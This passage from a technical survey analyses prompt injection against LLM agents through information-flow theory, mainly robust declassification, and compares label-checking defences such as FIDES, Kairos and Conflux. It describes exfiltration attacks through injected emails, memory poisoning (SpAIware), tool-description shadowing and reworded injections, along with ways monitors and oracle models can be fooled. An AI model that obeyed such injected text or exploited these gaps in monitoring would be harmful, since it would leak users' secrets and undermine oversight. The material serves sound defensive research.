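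An analysis must also specify what outsiders can see. Costa and colleagues assume that an attacker can tamper with untrusted data and observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see the model's queries and responses. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) distinguishes three observers. One sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them, another also sees when each step happens, and a third also sees which requests the system refuses. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injected email makes the agent try to use it. Outsiders cannot see the tool run, but if a refusal produces an error message that the attacker can read, the attacker learns the setting.

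With these choices made, let V(M, e) be everything the outsider observes when the agent works on mailbox M and the outsider's text is e. Hold the model's random choices fixed for now, and consider only runs that finish. The agent is robust if, for all mailboxes M₁ and M₂ and all texts e and e′,

V(M₁, e) = V(M₂, e) implies V(M₁, e′) = V(M₂, e′).

Nobody has to sort emails into harmless and malicious ones to use this condition, because it covers every pair of texts.

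### The email example in four runs

In the earlier example, a user asks for a summary of recent project emails to go to the manager. Consider two possible mailboxes, M₁ and M₂, that differ only in the top email. In that email, the finance director says that the company will bid for a competitor, offering 40 million euros in M₁ and 55 million in M₂. The outsider is a supplier. Their harmless email says that some parts will arrive on Thursday. Their injected email says the same and adds an instruction to send the top email to an outside address that the supplier controls. In this example, the model obeys the instruction.

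In the two harmless runs, the agent reads the mail, sends the manager a summary that mentions Thursday's delivery, and stops. The supplier receives nothing. In the two injected runs, the model requests a call that sends the director's email to the outside address, and the software carries it out. The supplier's view of each run is as follows:

| Top email | Harmless email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
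| M₁: bid of 40 million | Nothing | A message giving 40 million |
| M₂: bid of 55 million | Nothing | A message giving 55 million |

The harmless runs look alike but the injected runs do not, so the condition's premise holds and its conclusion fails. The agent is therefore not robust.

The right-hand column alone would show only that a secret reached the supplier, which the user might have wanted. Suppose the outsider were the company's lawyer and the user had asked the agent to forward them the director's email. The lawyer would then receive the figure in the harmless runs too. Because those runs would differ, the premise would fail and the condition would require nothing of this pair of mailboxes.

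The lawyer could also write an email that persuades the agent not to forward anything. This is an inept attack, since the lawyer only learns less. The 2006 definition counts it as a violation, but the simulation-based one does not. If the concern is exfiltration, the simulation-based definition gives the better result here, although the user has still lost a message.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) use a shorter version of this test. They run an agent once on a clean web page and once on a poisoned one, and count an attack as successful only if the clean run keeps a secret and the poisoned run leaks it. They don't need a second secret because theirs is an invented string that would not appear in a message by accident. A figure such as 40 million might, so a test with realistic data needs the second mailbox. A single set of four runs like the one above can refute robustness, but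 passing the test does not establish robustness for untested emails.

### Comparing with an agent that never obeys

Dongol's own criterion, *relative security*, also compares two pairs of runs. One pair comes from the real agent and the other from a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent passes if, whenever an attacker can use injection to tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also distinguish them. Dongol applies this criterion to 25 small example agents, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

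Relative security and robust declassification give different results for an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Suppose an outsider instead emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. This satisfies relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. The assistant violates robust declassification even without an injection, because the outsider's email determines whether the calendar is sent. To satisfy robust declassification, the designer would have to endorse the test for a meeting request. If the injected email also obtains a password-reset code, the agent violates both criteria, because no genuine request would have produced the code.

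Relative security can be too lenient when it allows the reference agent a different input for every pair of secrets. Dongol describes a reference agent that tells the attacker only whether a guess matches the secret, and an injection that makes the real agent send the whole secret. Some guess separates any two secrets, so the injection meets the criterion even though it reveals more than a single reply from the reference agent would. A stricter version of the criterion requires the same guess for every pair of secrets and rejects this injection.

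The reference agent needs a plan that a trusted component settled before any untrusted text arrived. The email agent has no such plan because its model picks each call as it goes, and Dongol excludes such agents. The comparison between harmless and injected emails still works for these agents.

### What injected text can change about a release

An email can change what an agent releases without containing an instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats a prompt in outside data as necessary for an indirect injection attack but not sufficient, since the agent may be authorized to follow it. Robust declassification is broader in one respect, because it also covers influence from data that contains no prompt. If a stranger falsely writes that the company's accountant has a new address, and the agent sends the accounts there, the stranger has influenced the release.

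*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that injected text can affect which tool the model selects, the arguments it supplies, and how it interprets earlier results. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes injections meant to change an agent's actions from those meant to change only the arguments and outputs. For a release decision, it helps to consider separately whether to send data, which data to send, to whom, and in what form.

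In the four runs above, the injection changed whether the agent contacted the supplier at all. That choice alone can carry information. Dongol considers an agent that is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's web address. An injected email contains instructions to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise. The control blocks requests to the attacker's address. Neither request contains the secret, but anyone who can see whether the newsletter request was sent learns whether the secret is 0.

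An injection can also change the data an agent sends without changing the decision to send. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction in a log file makes the agent include the application's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. The agent still uses the tool and the recipient the user chose. As in the laundering attack on the password checker, a legitimate release discloses the wrong secret.

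Whether the exfiltration violates robust declassification depends on what the attacker can read. If the person who wrote the log entry cannot read the teammate's mail, they learn nothing, and the definition is not violated with respect to them alone. The passwords have still gone to someone who should not have them. A cautious designer would therefore assume that the attacker can read anything the teammate can, which also covers the case where the two are working together.

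In the reverse case, the attacker changes the recipient, and the agent sends the right data to the wrong person. Dongol models an attack called shadowing, in which a malicious outside provider hides an instruction in the description of a tool that the agent loads. The instruction is to address the user's emails to the attacker, and the agent then sends them through a trusted provider's mail tool. Withdrawing the malicious provider's tool does not help, because the attack never calls it.

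The form of a message matters because software may act on it. EchoLeak, for example, leaked data through an image address in an answer to the user, who was the proper recipient. A choice between harmless messages can also disclose a secret. One of Dongol's agents sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, both public constants, and an injection makes the choice depend on the user's private notes. Another agent uses a secret to choose which of two pages to read on the attacker's server, so the attacker can learn the secret from the server's records even though the agent only reads.

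A filter that searches outgoing text for the secret would find nothing in either of the last two cases. The four-run comparison detects both, as long as V includes everything that reaches the attacker's server.

### Untrusted influence and secret data together

Suppose for a moment that one could see exactly what influenced each call. Every call that outsiders can observe would then fall into one of four groups:

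| | Public data | Secret data |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted influence only** | The user has the agent publish the shop's opening hours | The user has the agent send a confidential report to the auditor |
| **Untrusted influence** | An injected email makes the agent send out a public brochure | An injected email makes the agent send out the finance director's message |

Exfiltration is the bottom right cell, and isolating it requires both confidentiality and integrity labels. Confidentiality labels alone narrow the cases to the right-hand column, which also contains the report to the auditor, while integrity labels alone narrow them to the bottom row, which also contains a pointless but harmless mailing.

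Attacks in the bottom left cell can still be serious, because injected text can make an agent delete files or place orders without disclosing anything. Injected text can also do harm without involving a tool. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews papers and gives one too favorable a report because the paper contains praise of itself. They require, as a separate property, that a decision stay the same when someone adds text irrelevant to the right answer. Robust declassification does not address either problem.

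In practice the context label must be used in place of that knowledge, so the manager's summary goes in the bottom right cell with the stolen message. If the data is labeled correctly, the cell therefore contains every exfiltration by injected text, but it may also contain a lot of legitimate work.

### When the model's outputs are random

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random, so running the email example again may give a different table. If the agent sends the supplier an acknowledgement, its wording can differ between two harmless runs for reasons unrelated to the bid. If the model obeys an injection one time in ten, both injected runs will usually look harmless. The comparison therefore has to be between probability distributions over what the attacker sees.

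Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, work this out for noninterference. They define LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model carry labels. If two starting states look the same to an observer, ordinary probabilistic noninterference requires μ = ν, where μ and ν are the distributions of what that observer sees at the end of a run from each state.

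That is too strict for a system that stops a run when a label check fails, because a secret may affect whether the run finishes. In LLMbda the probabilities in μ can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of getting no result. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν *compatible* if there is a third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

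Their version of noninterference requires compatible distributions instead of equal ones. To check it, take the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome and add them up. Suppose the observer can receive one of two acknowledgements:

| Outcome | First mailbox | Second mailbox | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Received" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Thank you" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.1 | not counted |

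The larger values add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. They would become equal if the unfinished runs finished in the right way. If the second mailbox gave 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the sum would be 1.2, so no ω could cover both.

For agents that always finish, compatible distributions have to be equal. For others, the difference that an observer can detect is limited by how often runs fail to finish. Garby and colleagues measure it by the statistical distance

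Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|,

and show that this is at most the average of the two probabilities of getting no result. In the table both numbers are 0.15. The limit applies to one run, though. They warn that a retry loop outside the tracked program can run it repeatedly and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

They prove that every LLMbda program without endorsement has this property, including programs that ask the model to write code and then run it. The proof constructs ω from modified runs of the program, which skip any part of the computation once its label exceeds what the observer may see. These runs cannot depend on the hidden data, so they give the same distribution for both starting states, and they produce each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does. A second theorem shows that secrets still do not reach public outputs when endorsement is allowed and an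 attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proof assistant Lean has checked both results.

These theorems are about keeping secrets in, whereas robust declassification is about systems that let some out. Garby and colleagues do apply a robustness restriction to endorsement, which prevents endorsed code from creating more code that endorses things. A probabilistic condition for releases takes a further step, which is an interpretation and not one of their theorems. Let D(M, e) be the distribution of what the outsider sees when the agent works on mailbox M with text e. For an agent that always finishes, the condition from the start of this section becomes

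D(M₁, e) = D(M₂, e) implies D(M₁, e′) = D(M₂, e′).

Exact equality causes trouble here. Suppose that even with a harmless email the model sends the director's message to the supplier by mistake once in a million runs. The two harmless distributions then differ very slightly, the premise is false, and the condition permits an injection that works 99 per cent of the time. It is more useful to limit how much an injection adds. For a harmless email e₀ and a small tolerance ε, one can require that, for every other email e′,

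Δ(D(M₁, e′), D(M₂, e′)) ≤ Δ(D(M₁, e₀), D(M₂, e₀)) + ε.

In this example, the distance Δ is 0.000001 for the harmless email and 0.99 for the injected one. If the two mailboxes are equally likely, an attacker who sees one run can guess the right mailbox with probability ½ + Δ/2, which is barely above 50 per cent for the harmless email and 99.5 per cent for the injected one. This version needs somebody to choose the harmless email. The tolerance also has to be very small, because an outsider can send many emails and combine what they learn.

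### Rules that count an agent's abilities

Willison's lethal trifecta is much easier to apply. A designer lists what the agent can do and removes private data, untrusted text or the ability to communicate. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is similar. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state, such as deleting a file.

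One of Dongol's example agents holds an account number. The agent is safe if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it leaks the number if it can do both. Checking each tool separately would miss this leak.

Both rules nevertheless forbid some robust agents from running unattended. For example, an agent might send the week's sales figures to the manager every Monday and then read customers' reviews. It has private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages in the same session. Dongol proves that a similar agent is secure. That agent sends the user's calendar, which uses up its allowance of one message, and only then reads an outsider's email, so it cannot send any message requested in the email. This order is enough to keep the outsider from influencing the release, but both rules depend only on which abilities an agent has, regardless of the order in which it uses them.

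The same lists can also miss attacks. SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, worked across separate conversations. In the first, a web page or document made the assistant store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made the assistant show an image whose address contained the user's messages. A designer who checked each conversation separately might find untrusted text and a change of state in the first, then private data and communication in a later one, and approve both. The designer can count correctly only by tracking that the stored instruction came from an untrusted source, which amounts to keeping an integrity label on it.

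Simply dividing text into trusted and untrusted also works poorly for colleagues. The designer may reasonably treat a coworker's email as trusted, yet the coworker may want figures that only the finance department should see. Chong and Myers's condition for mutually distrustful parties covers this case because, unlike the two rules, it depends on whether each person who would gain access influenced the release.

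So the rules work better as a warning than as a definition. An agent with all three abilities is worth examining more closely, and a designer who wants to keep all three has to control how they interact.

### Relying on the model to refuse

Developers can also train or instruct the model not to obey injected text. This changes how likely a violation is but does not rule one out. Rahman and Kim found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked a secret in none of their trials with openly worded injections, but in 40 per cent of trials with reworded versions of a single attack. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist injections still leaked in 32.5 per cent of trials with reworded attacks. On the same kind of agent, the rate fell to zero when software restricted where the agent could send messages, or when the model that read the page had no access to the secret.

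The models in these experiments are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even in the same study, the ChatGPT product leaked in none of 48 trials, for reasons that Rahman and Kim could not determine. However, the true rate could still be as high as 7.4 per cent with that many trials, and they tried only a handful of pages. The restriction on destinations did not depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack could not get around it.

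## Checking the labels on each outgoing tool call

Software that checks an agent's tool calls can stop a leak even after the model has obeyed an injection, if the attacker's text cannot change what the check relies on. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that such a check needs more than the text itself. Suppose the same document reaches an agent in two runs, written by an authorised colleague in one and by an attacker in the other. A deterministic defence that sees only the user's request and the text must give the same answer both times, so it either allows an unauthorised action in one run or blocks an authorised one in the other. A record of who wrote the document, such as an integrity label, distinguishes the two runs.

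Costa and colleagues built a label check into an agent system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). The full system can also hide untrusted text from the planner, but the check is easiest to follow in the basic loop, where the model reads everything.

### The labelled loop

The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request normally start with the label (trusted, public). The loop then runs as follows:

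1. The software sends the conversation to the model. The model's output inherits the context label.
2. If the output requests a tool call, the software labels the call and each of its arguments. In the basic loop they all get the label of the model's output.
3. The software evaluates a policy on these labels. If the call fails, the tool does not run.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs, and the software labels the result.
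5. The software adds the result to the conversation, joins its label to the context label, and returns to step 1.

Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to call the tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments, and ℓ_read the join of the labels of all the stored data that the tool reads. The label of the result is

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ ℓ_read.

Any stored data that the tool changes also gets this label. This matters for attacks like SpAIware, which plant an instruction in an assistant's memory. The instruction stays untrusted there, and any later conversation that loads it becomes untrusted too.

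A tool can label a whole result or label each field separately, for example by marking an email's date as trusted and its body as untrusted. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues wrapped existing tools in small functions that attach the labels. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have since shared the email more widely.

In the basic loop, the context label can only become more restrictive. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every later call in that conversation is untrusted. Other researchers have tried to relax this rule by finding the messages that influenced a response and regenerating the response from those alone, which can give it a less restrictive label. FIDES could accommodate that method but keeps the conservative rule for simplicity.

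### Two policies and the email example

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 3. The *trusted-context policy* applies to consequential calls, meaning those whose effects matter enough that an attacker should not be able to cause them. It allows such a call only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, anything).

The *reader policy* applies to calls that send data over a channel, such as an email to several people or a message to a group chat. Let R be the set of people who can read the channel and S the set of people who may read the data. The policy allows the call only if

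R ⊆ S,

so everyone who will receive the data must already be entitled to it.

The summary and the attempted theft from the email example show how the policies differ. Suppose that sending email counts as consequential, that emails from colleagues are trusted, and that only the user has received all of the emails, so the permitted readers of the context are {user}. In the third row, the manager has also received copies of all the emails.

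| Call | Context label | Neither policy | Trusted context only | Readers only | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to manager, after colleagues' emails only | (trusted, {user}) | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Summary to manager, after the supplier's email too | (untrusted, {user}) | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same, but the manager has copies of every email | (untrusted, {user, manager}) | Runs | Blocked | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
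| Director's message to the outside address | (untrusted, {user}) | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Either policy alone stops the theft. The trusted-context policy blocks it because the supplier's text is in the conversation, and the reader policy blocks it because the owner of the outside address isn't allowed to read the director's message. The policies differ on the summary. If the conversation contains only colleagues' emails, the trusted-context policy lets the user send the summary to a manager who hasn't seen the news in it, while the reader policy forbids that. If the manager already has all the emails, the reader policy allows the summary even with the supplier's email in the conversation.

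Requiring both policies blocks all four calls. An email would pass only if nothing untrusted had entered the conversation and every recipient could already read everything in it. That gives strong protection, but it allows no declassification.

For most tools that send messages, Costa and colleagues used the combination in the last column. Their software first checked the readers and, if that check failed, still allowed the call if it came from a trusted context. Tools that delete files, transfer money or change passwords always needed a trusted context. Only the tool that adds participants to a calendar event had to satisfy both policies. Their reader check was slightly stricter than the formula above, because it blocked any outgoing message containing an untrusted link. Opening such a link could send data to a web server.

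Microsoft's June 2026 sample policy for Teams channels follows the same pattern, but asks the user instead of refusing. When the agent tries to post, the software looks up the channel's current members and checks whether any of them are not already allowed to read the content. If so, and the context is untrusted, it asks the user whether to disclose the content to those members.

### Why trusted context makes a release robust

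Costa and colleagues say that applying the trusted-context policy without the reader policy corresponds to "a form of" robust declassification. They reason that messages to people who aren't entitled to the data can then arise only in trusted contexts, and so "can be assumed to be intentional". They also use the term when a call needs to satisfy only one of the two policies, and the same reasoning applies.

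The four-run comparison from the previous section supports the remark. Under the trusted-context policy, emails the agent sends before reading the supplier's text cannot depend on it. Once the agent has read the text, the software blocks all further emails, whatever the text contains. The supplier therefore sees the same thing with the injected email as with the harmless one, and the injection reveals nothing new about the bid.

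If a tool call has to satisfy only one of the two policies, the agent can do more after reading the supplier's email. For instance, it can reply to the supplier as long as the supplier is allowed to read everything in the conversation. The supplier's text can influence that reply, but the reply draws only on data the supplier is allowed to read.

The trusted-context policy also resembles the 2006 typing rule of Myers and colleagues, which allows a declassification only if the program point and the data are both trusted. In an agent, ℓ₀ corresponds to the label of the program point, and the argument labels correspond to the label of the data. The policy as stated above checks all of these labels, but Costa and colleagues checked only ℓ₀ in their experiments. This makes no difference in the basic loop, where a call and its arguments have the same label. In the full system, however, a trusted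 call can have an untrusted argument that the planner has never read. Checking only the call's label then leaves the same gap as the 2003 typing rule, under which an attacker could not cause a release but could influence which data it contained.

The remark holds only if the model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request are all trustworthy. Dongol's shadowing attack hides an instruction in a malicious provider's tool description, so the instruction would enter the loop with a trusted label and pass the check. The labels also have to be correct. If the mail system marks a colleague's email as trusted, any instruction in text the colleague pasted from a stranger is trusted too.

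The designer must also classify a tool as consequential if outsiders can observe its effects. The basic loop treats the agent's reply to its user as harmless and doesn't check it, but EchoLeak got data out through such a reply. Costa and colleagues note that the software can also check replies where this matters. Microsoft later suggested treating any link an application displays as a public channel unless it leads to an approved host.

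"Intentional" is a stronger claim than "robust", because a model can misread its user's request without any help from an attacker. In Microsoft's example of Alex's inbox, Marco has no right to see Priya's sales figures. If the system trusts email from colleagues, the trusted-context policy lets the agent include the figures in a reply to Marco. The policy would allow this even if Marco had deliberately asked for them, since it does not count him as an attacker.

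The reader policy catches this mistake because Marco is not a permitted reader of Priya's email. Applying it does not require judging who is trustworthy. On its own, though, the policy does not stop an injection from taking control of the agent. The supplier could still make the agent delete files or send unwanted messages to people permitted to read them. The policy limits only where data can go, and it does so by forbidding all declassification, so there are no releases for an attacker to influence.

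An outsider can also use the trusted-context policy to obstruct the user. Once the agent has read any email from the supplier, even a friendly one, the policy blocks the summary. The supplier learns nothing from this, so it is an attack on availability and doesn't make a release less robust.

Chong and Myers's condition, R₂ ∩ W ⊆ R₁, suggests a finer test, because it blocks a release only if someone who may have influenced it (W) can read the data afterwards (R₂) but could not before (R₁). Applying it to the email agent is an interpretation, since they designed it for programs. Suppose that the manager wrote none of the emails and that the outside address belongs to the supplier:

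| Call | R₁ | R₂ | R₂ ∩ W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to manager | {user} | {user, manager} | {user} | Allowed |
| Director's message to supplier | {user} | {user, supplier} | {user, supplier} | Blocked |

The two calls have the same context label, but the condition distinguishes them because the supplier influenced the release and the manager did not. FIDES could represent W, since its integrity labels may be sets of writers, but its policies check only whether a label is trusted. To apply the condition, the software would have to know who controls each address and treat any unfamiliar one as the attacker's. The condition would also allow an injected email to make the agent send the director's message to the manager, because the supplier gains nothing from that. To restrict the manager's access, a system would still need the user to decide what the manager may see.

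### What explicit secrecy covers

The formal guarantee Costa and colleagues offer for the loop is *explicit secrecy*, a confidentiality property that rules out copying secret data to places an observer may read. It does not cover what the observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls.

As before, d₁ ≈ d₂ means that the observer cannot tell two states of the data apart. Run the agent from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of the calls that it makes. This g is a function, so one can also apply it to d₂, which amounts to repeating the same calls on different data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run,

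d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Noninterference is similar, except that the agent chooses its calls afresh when it starts from d₂. Suppose the user asks the agent to order brochures from a printer if the company's bid is over 50 million euros. The agent sends the order if the bid is 55 million and does nothing if it is 40 million. The printer can tell the two cases apart, so the agent violates noninterference. It still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the text of the order doesn't depend on the bid, so repeating the same calls on the other mailbox produces the same order.

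Taken literally, the definition is too weak for an agent. It holds the conversation fixed when the calls are repeated, including the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent reads "40 million" and emails it to the supplier, repeating that call on the other mailbox sends "40 million" again, so even this plain leak would satisfy the definition. To work as intended, the definition has to let text that the model copies from a tool result into a later call vary with the data it came from. The reader policy doesn't have this problem, because the email's text inherits the label of everything the model read.

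On the intended reading, explicit secrecy and robust declassification are independent of each other:

| What the agent does | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Robust declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders brochures if the bid is over 50 million, at the user's request | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Forwards the director's message to a lawyer, at the user's request | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
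| Sends the supplier a fixed greeting only if the bid is over 50 million, because of an injected email | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Sends the supplier the director's message, because of an injected email | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Explicit secrecy compares two states of the data and does not model an attacker who changes anything. It therefore rules out the lawyer's email, which the user wanted, and permits the greeting, which lets the supplier learn something about the bid. Robust declassification depends on whether untrusted text influenced the release, so it permits the email and rules out the greeting.

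The guarantee therefore supports the reader policy but provides little assurance about the trusted-context policy, which is meant to let some secrets out. Costa and colleagues do not prove a theorem about robust declassification, and they argue only informally that the loop achieves explicit secrecy. They chose explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, as had earlier systems such as TaintDroid, which tracked private data on Android phones.

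In the basic loop, the reader policy is somewhat stricter than explicit secrecy requires. Even the fixed greeting inherits the label of the director's message, so the software would refuse to send it to the supplier. The order of an agent's calls, or a refusal, can still reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) shows this with an example in which an agent fails to open a protected file and then emails an outsider that the file exists.

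### Where later systems place the check

Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced the release on 20 May 2026 in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works from outside the agent and needs no changes to it. Conflux labels an action with the people who influenced it.

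| Design | Labels | Where the check happens | What governs the release of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Teams policy | Trusted or untrusted; sets of readers | Before the tool runs | Integrity: a trusted context is enough |
| Agent Framework | Trusted or untrusted; public, private or user identity | In the agent's software, before the tool runs | A separate confidentiality limit for each tool |
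| Kairos | Trusted or untrusted; sensitivity from public to critical | At the edge of a virtual machine | Two separate checks; a model or person decides if either fails |
| Conflux | Set of people who influenced the action | Immediately before the action takes effect | Separate checks on visibility and consent |

In Agent Framework, a developer can give each tool two settings. One makes the tool refuse to run if the context is untrusted, and the other sets the highest confidentiality that the context may have. Microsoft demonstrates them with an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with an instruction to read a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a public comment:

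1. The agent reads the report, and the context becomes (untrusted, public).
2. The model obeys the instruction and reads the file. The software allows this, and the context becomes (untrusted, private).
3. The model tries to post the comment. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

If the report had instead told the agent to overwrite a project file, the other setting would have blocked the write, because the file-writing tool does not accept calls from untrusted contexts.

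Under either setting, a trusted context is not enough to permit the release of private data. If a maintainer asked the agent to publish part of a private file, with no untrusted text in the conversation, the call to the commenting tool would still be blocked. The maintainer would have to approve the exception by hand, in a prompt that names the tool and the label that caused the block. Agent Framework can therefore apply the reader policy or require both policies, but it leaves declassification to a person.

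Because the checks are separate, a missing confidentiality label can also let secrets leak. In the May release, the software treated the output of a tool without labels as trusted and public. The framework's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. The new default does fail closed for tools that refuse untrusted contexts, but if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads secret files, the secrets count as public and pass the commenting tool's confidentiality limit. The developer could prevent this leak by making the commenting tool refuse untrusted contexts too, but then the agent could no longer comment on a stranger's bug report without approval.

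An agent that writes and runs its own programs can send data from a script without calling any tool that the framework checks. Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, therefore runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all have to cross the virtual machine's boundary as file or network operations, and Kairos checks them there.

The monitor at the boundary cannot see the model's context, so it has no context label. It keeps a record of the values that the agent has received from trusted sources, starting with those in the user's request, and another of the sensitive data that the agent has read. When the agent tries to do something outside the machine, the monitor applies three tests in order:

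1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. The values that steer the action, such as the recipient or the command to run, must match values from trusted sources.
3. The recipient must be cleared for any sensitive data that the monitor finds in the message.

If an action passes all three tests, the monitor releases it. If it fails the second or third, the monitor sends it to an *oracle*, which is another language model by default but can also be a person. Hempel and colleagues call the oracle the point of endorsement and declassification.

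If the user's request gives the manager's email address, that address passes the second test, even though the supplier's email is in the conversation. If the operator has also cleared the manager for project news, the summary goes out without a question. The attempted theft fails the second test because the outside address appears only in the supplier's email. Kairos can distinguish the two calls by where the address came from, which a context label doesn't record.

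Matching values has weaknesses that joining labels does not. The monitor ignores spaces and capitalisation when it compares text, but it would not recognise a password spelled backwards. Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent doesn't disguise values like this. Matching also doesn't show whether the user or an injected prompt led the agent to use a trusted value. If the user's request mentions both the manager and an auditor, an injected email could make the agent send the auditor something meant for the manager, and the auditor's address would pass. The third test would stop this only if the auditor lacked clearance for the data.

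Some actions look harmless until later steps show their purpose, so the monitor can hold an action while the agent continues. In one example, a coding agent follows a web guide's instruction to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Kairos installs the script only in a temporary copy of the files. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the attempt, and the oracle then discards the script. The monitor cannot hold a request whose answer the agent needs, so the oracle has to decide on it before it goes out.

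The oracle uses the untrusted content that led to an action as evidence, so an attacker can try to influence the release decision through that content. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is a target for injection. They limit the damage by letting it decide only the cases that the fixed tests leave open, and they never let it override a refusal by the operator's rules. Even so, releases that depend on a model's reading of the attacker's text aren't robust under the 2006 definition. An oracle that refused every release would avoid this problem but would also prevent declassification.

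Conflux doesn't divide people into trusted and untrusted. Its integrity label is the set W of everyone whose information reached an action, and it relies on the permissions that an organisation already keeps for its staff. It allows an action a only if W is known, contains at least one person, and

every person in W has permission to do a.

In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. Ben's report influences the new value, so Ava and Ben both need permission to update the record. The system checks their permissions again immediately before the update takes effect, in case they have changed.

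Adding a person to W can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of its work matters. Suppose Ava alone may do one task with her own document, and Ben alone may do another with his. An agent that reads both documents first can do neither task. It can complete Ava's task if it does so before opening Ben's document. Running the two tasks in isolated branches lets it complete both.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that under this rule no action goes ahead if someone who influenced it lacked permission for it. The proof assumes that the system records everyone who influenced each action. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, W no longer includes the attacker and the rule no longer protects against them.

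The theorem does not cover exfiltration. Conflux treats sending a message as a disclosure and separately checks who may see the content and whether the people concerned have consented. The permission rule alone would not prevent exfiltration. If Marco may post in a company channel and his email prompts an agent to post sales figures there, the rule allows the post because everyone in W has permission to post, even if the channel's members are not allowed to see the figures. Conflux records the same set W that Chong and Myers use, but its central rule compares W with permissions to act, not with the people who gain access to the data.

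The practical evidence for Conflux is also thin so far. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt exhaustively checked small models of the system. They also ran it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with injected attacks, but the agent only read data in those runs, so the results cannot show whether Conflux would stop an agent from carrying out a harmful action.

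## Keeping untrusted text out of the decision to release

Under the trusted-context policy, one email from a supplier stops the basic loop from sending the manager a summary. *APPA* (2026), which proposes ways for an agent to recover from such blocks, describes the agent as permanently stranded once it has taken in untrusted data.

The planner often does not need to read the email, because the user's request already specifies that a message should go to the manager. If the software passes the email's text from one tool to another without showing it to the planner, the decision to send the message stays trusted.

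### Hidden variables

The full version of FIDES uses variables to keep untrusted text out of the decision to release data. When a tool returns restricted data, the software stores the data under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can write that name in a later tool call, and the software fills in the content.

Two procedures do the work. Costa and colleagues call them HIDE and EXPAND. Let ℓ_ctx be the context label and ℓ the label of some item in a tool's result. HIDE runs before the result enters the conversation:

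- If ℓ ⋢ ℓ_ctx, the software stores the item together with its label and puts a fresh name in its place.
- If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_ctx, the item stays readable, and the software checks any fields inside it in the same way.

Anything that would have changed the context label is now stored in a variable, so the label stays the same. When the planner requests a tool call, EXPAND replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored content and its label, and then the policy check runs.

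Suppose the user asks the agent to forward the three most recent emails to the manager. The emails are from the finance director, a colleague and the supplier.

| Step | What the planner sees or writes | Context label | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | The request | (trusted, public) | |
| Mail tool returns the emails, and HIDE stores them | Three names | (trusted, public) | Director's and colleague's emails: (trusted, secret). Supplier's email: (untrusted, public) |
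| Planner requests a message to the manager | The manager's address and the three names | (trusted, public) | Call and recipient: (trusted, public) |
| EXPAND fills in the message | Nothing new | (trusted, public) | Message: (untrusted, secret) |
| Mail tool returns a confirmation, and HIDE stores it | One more name | (trusted, public) | Confirmation: (untrusted, secret) |

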